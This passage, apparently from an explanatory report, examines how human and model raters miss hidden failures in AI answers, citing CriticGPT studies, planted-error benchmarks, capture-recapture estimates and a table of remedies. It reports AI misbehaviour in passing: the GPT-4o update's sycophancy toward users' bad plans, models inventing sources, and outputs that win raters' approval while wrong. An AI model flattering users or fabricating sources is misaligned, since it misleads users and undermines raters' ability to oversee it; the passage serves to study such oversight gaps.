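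The same study examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When a second contractor rated such answers without help, 6% received a substantially lower rating. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with that critique, 24% did. A developer who saw only the 6% might conclude that nearly all the answers were sound. But the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had criticized, so the gap partly reflects which answers people reviewed. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticism.

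Another experiment by McAleese and colleagues was closer to a test of preference labels. They showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques from a language model did not significantly improve it. On pairs like these, a developer could collect any number of labels without learning which program works.

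More recent studies mostly measure how well language models, rather than people, find errors. *FLAWS* (2025) had models plant errors in scientific papers and tested whether other models could find them. In one check, human annotators judged 53 of 59 errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 planted by GPT-5 to be valid. This suggests that models can produce test material at low cost, but people still need to screen it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often rejected correct programs and accepted faulty ones, so models can't simply replace human reviewers.

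The main weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier to see than natural ones. Whoever plants an error has to think of it first, and usually changes something specific. A natural error can run through a whole argument or depend on how distant parts of a program interact. If raters notice 30% of planted errors but only 10% of natural ones, a developer who uses the 30% figure to estimate the number of natural errors will underestimate it by a factor of three.

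McAleese and colleagues, by contrast, found that their planted bugs were harder to catch than bugs contractors had noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary output. This offers limited reassurance, because someone had already caught every bug in the second group, and nobody knows how hard the remaining natural bugs are to catch. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limitation in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a later OpenAI project that tested an automated code reviewer on real problems from OpenAI's own code. The test included only problems that people had already identified.

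Thoroughly rechecking real data avoids the question of whether planted errors are realistic. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) used a language model to help recheck 100 records of how scientific papers had collected their data. Human annotators had already been through a round of quality control, but 26% of the records were still wrong (95% interval about 18% to 35%). The recheck may also have missed errors, which would make the true share higher.

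The overlap between independent raters can also be used to estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose two raters mark errors in the same set of answers. Each finds 30, and nine of these are the same. The second rater found nine of the first rater's 30 errors, which suggests a noticing rate of 30% and a total of about 100 errors. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. But if some errors are easier to see than others, both raters will tend to find the easy ones, and the estimate will be too low. If there were really 100 errors and the correlation in what the raters notice were 0.3, they would share about 15 errors, and the same calculation would give a total of only about 59. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither rater could notice.

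### What brings hidden failures into view

The table compares four remedies by which kind of hidden failure they can reveal.

| Remedy | Almost nobody notices | A minority notices | Appeal outweighs the failure | Must the developer suspect the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts chosen to trigger it | Only with a separate check | Yes | Only with a separate check | Yes |
| A specific factual question | If raters have the means to check | Yes | Yes, if raters can recognize the failure | Usually |
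| Reading dissenters' reasons | No | Yes | If some raters reject the answer and explain why | No |
| Outcomes checked later | If the failure has a visible consequence | Same | Same | No, but the developer must choose which outcomes to track |

Prompts chosen to trigger a rare failure make it appear often enough to measure with fewer labels. In the earlier example, they cut the number needed from 632,000 to about 250. But they don't make raters more observant or less swayed by charm. To test for sycophancy, a developer could write prompts in which a user describes a bad plan, but if raters like having their plans praised, they will still prefer the flattering answer. So someone has to decide in advance what a good answer would contain. Suspecting the failure is not enough, since OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update but had not built a test for it.

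Asking raters whether a source exists, instead of which answer is better, keeps them from rewarding an answer for its charm. It also makes raters more consistent. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more on whether a review mentioned a particular bug than on other features of the review. But specific questions only work if raters can determine the answer. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators whether outputs were correct rather than which they liked, and the evaluators still approved many wrong ones. By contrast, the experts in the MKA benchmark agreed almost perfectly when their criteria stated what to look for.

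A specific question can also prompt false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that detailed instructions could lead models to report errors that did not exist. People may do the same, though the study did not test them.

A broader factual question, such as whether every claim in an answer is true, requires less foresight because the developer does not need to suspect invented sources in particular. If a model invents a source in 2% of its answers, a fact-checker who verified every claim in 150 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one invented source. However, the developer would have to pay for much slower work than ordinary labeling.

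By reading the reasons raters give, a developer can discover a failure without already suspecting it. In the example with 632,000 labels, about 1% of the people who prefer the sound version do so because they noticed an invented source. If they all mention it, a developer who reads 300 randomly chosen reasons for preferring that version has a 95% chance of finding at least one such comment. The developer can't judge from one comment how common the problem is, but does learn what to test.

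There is some evidence that other annotators often come to agree with a dissenter. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how language models respond when a user's question contains a factual error. While developing the labeling rules, the researchers found that disagreements often arose because one annotator had missed a relevant phrase, and that this annotator would later agree that it counted. The researchers then showed annotators working in other languages the lead annotator's labels first, but let them disagree. This should reduce omissions, but annotators may also repeat the lead annotator's mistakes.

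*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in model answers, had two native speakers independently highlight and explain errors in each answer. Each then judged the errors the other had found, and both judged additional errors proposed by language models. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. This procedure let one person bring an error to the others' attention, but it also let one skeptical checker remove a real error.

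Later outcomes can reveal failures that no rater noticed. A program may crash, or a customer may complain that a recommended product doesn't exist. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that when an automated reviewer commented on code, programmers changed it in 52.7% of cases. This is useful but imperfect evidence, because a persuasive comment could also lead someone to change correct code. The team also saw fewer cases in which finished code later needed a bug fix. That measure depends less on how convincing the comments were, but it still includes only bugs that someone eventually found.

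Users may suffer the consequences of a failure before the developer recognizes it. OpenAI recognized the problem with GPT-4o within days, but only after releasing the update. Other failures may never produce a complaint. A person who doesn't look up an invented source has nothing to report, so the failure can remain hidden long after release unless someone checks the sources.
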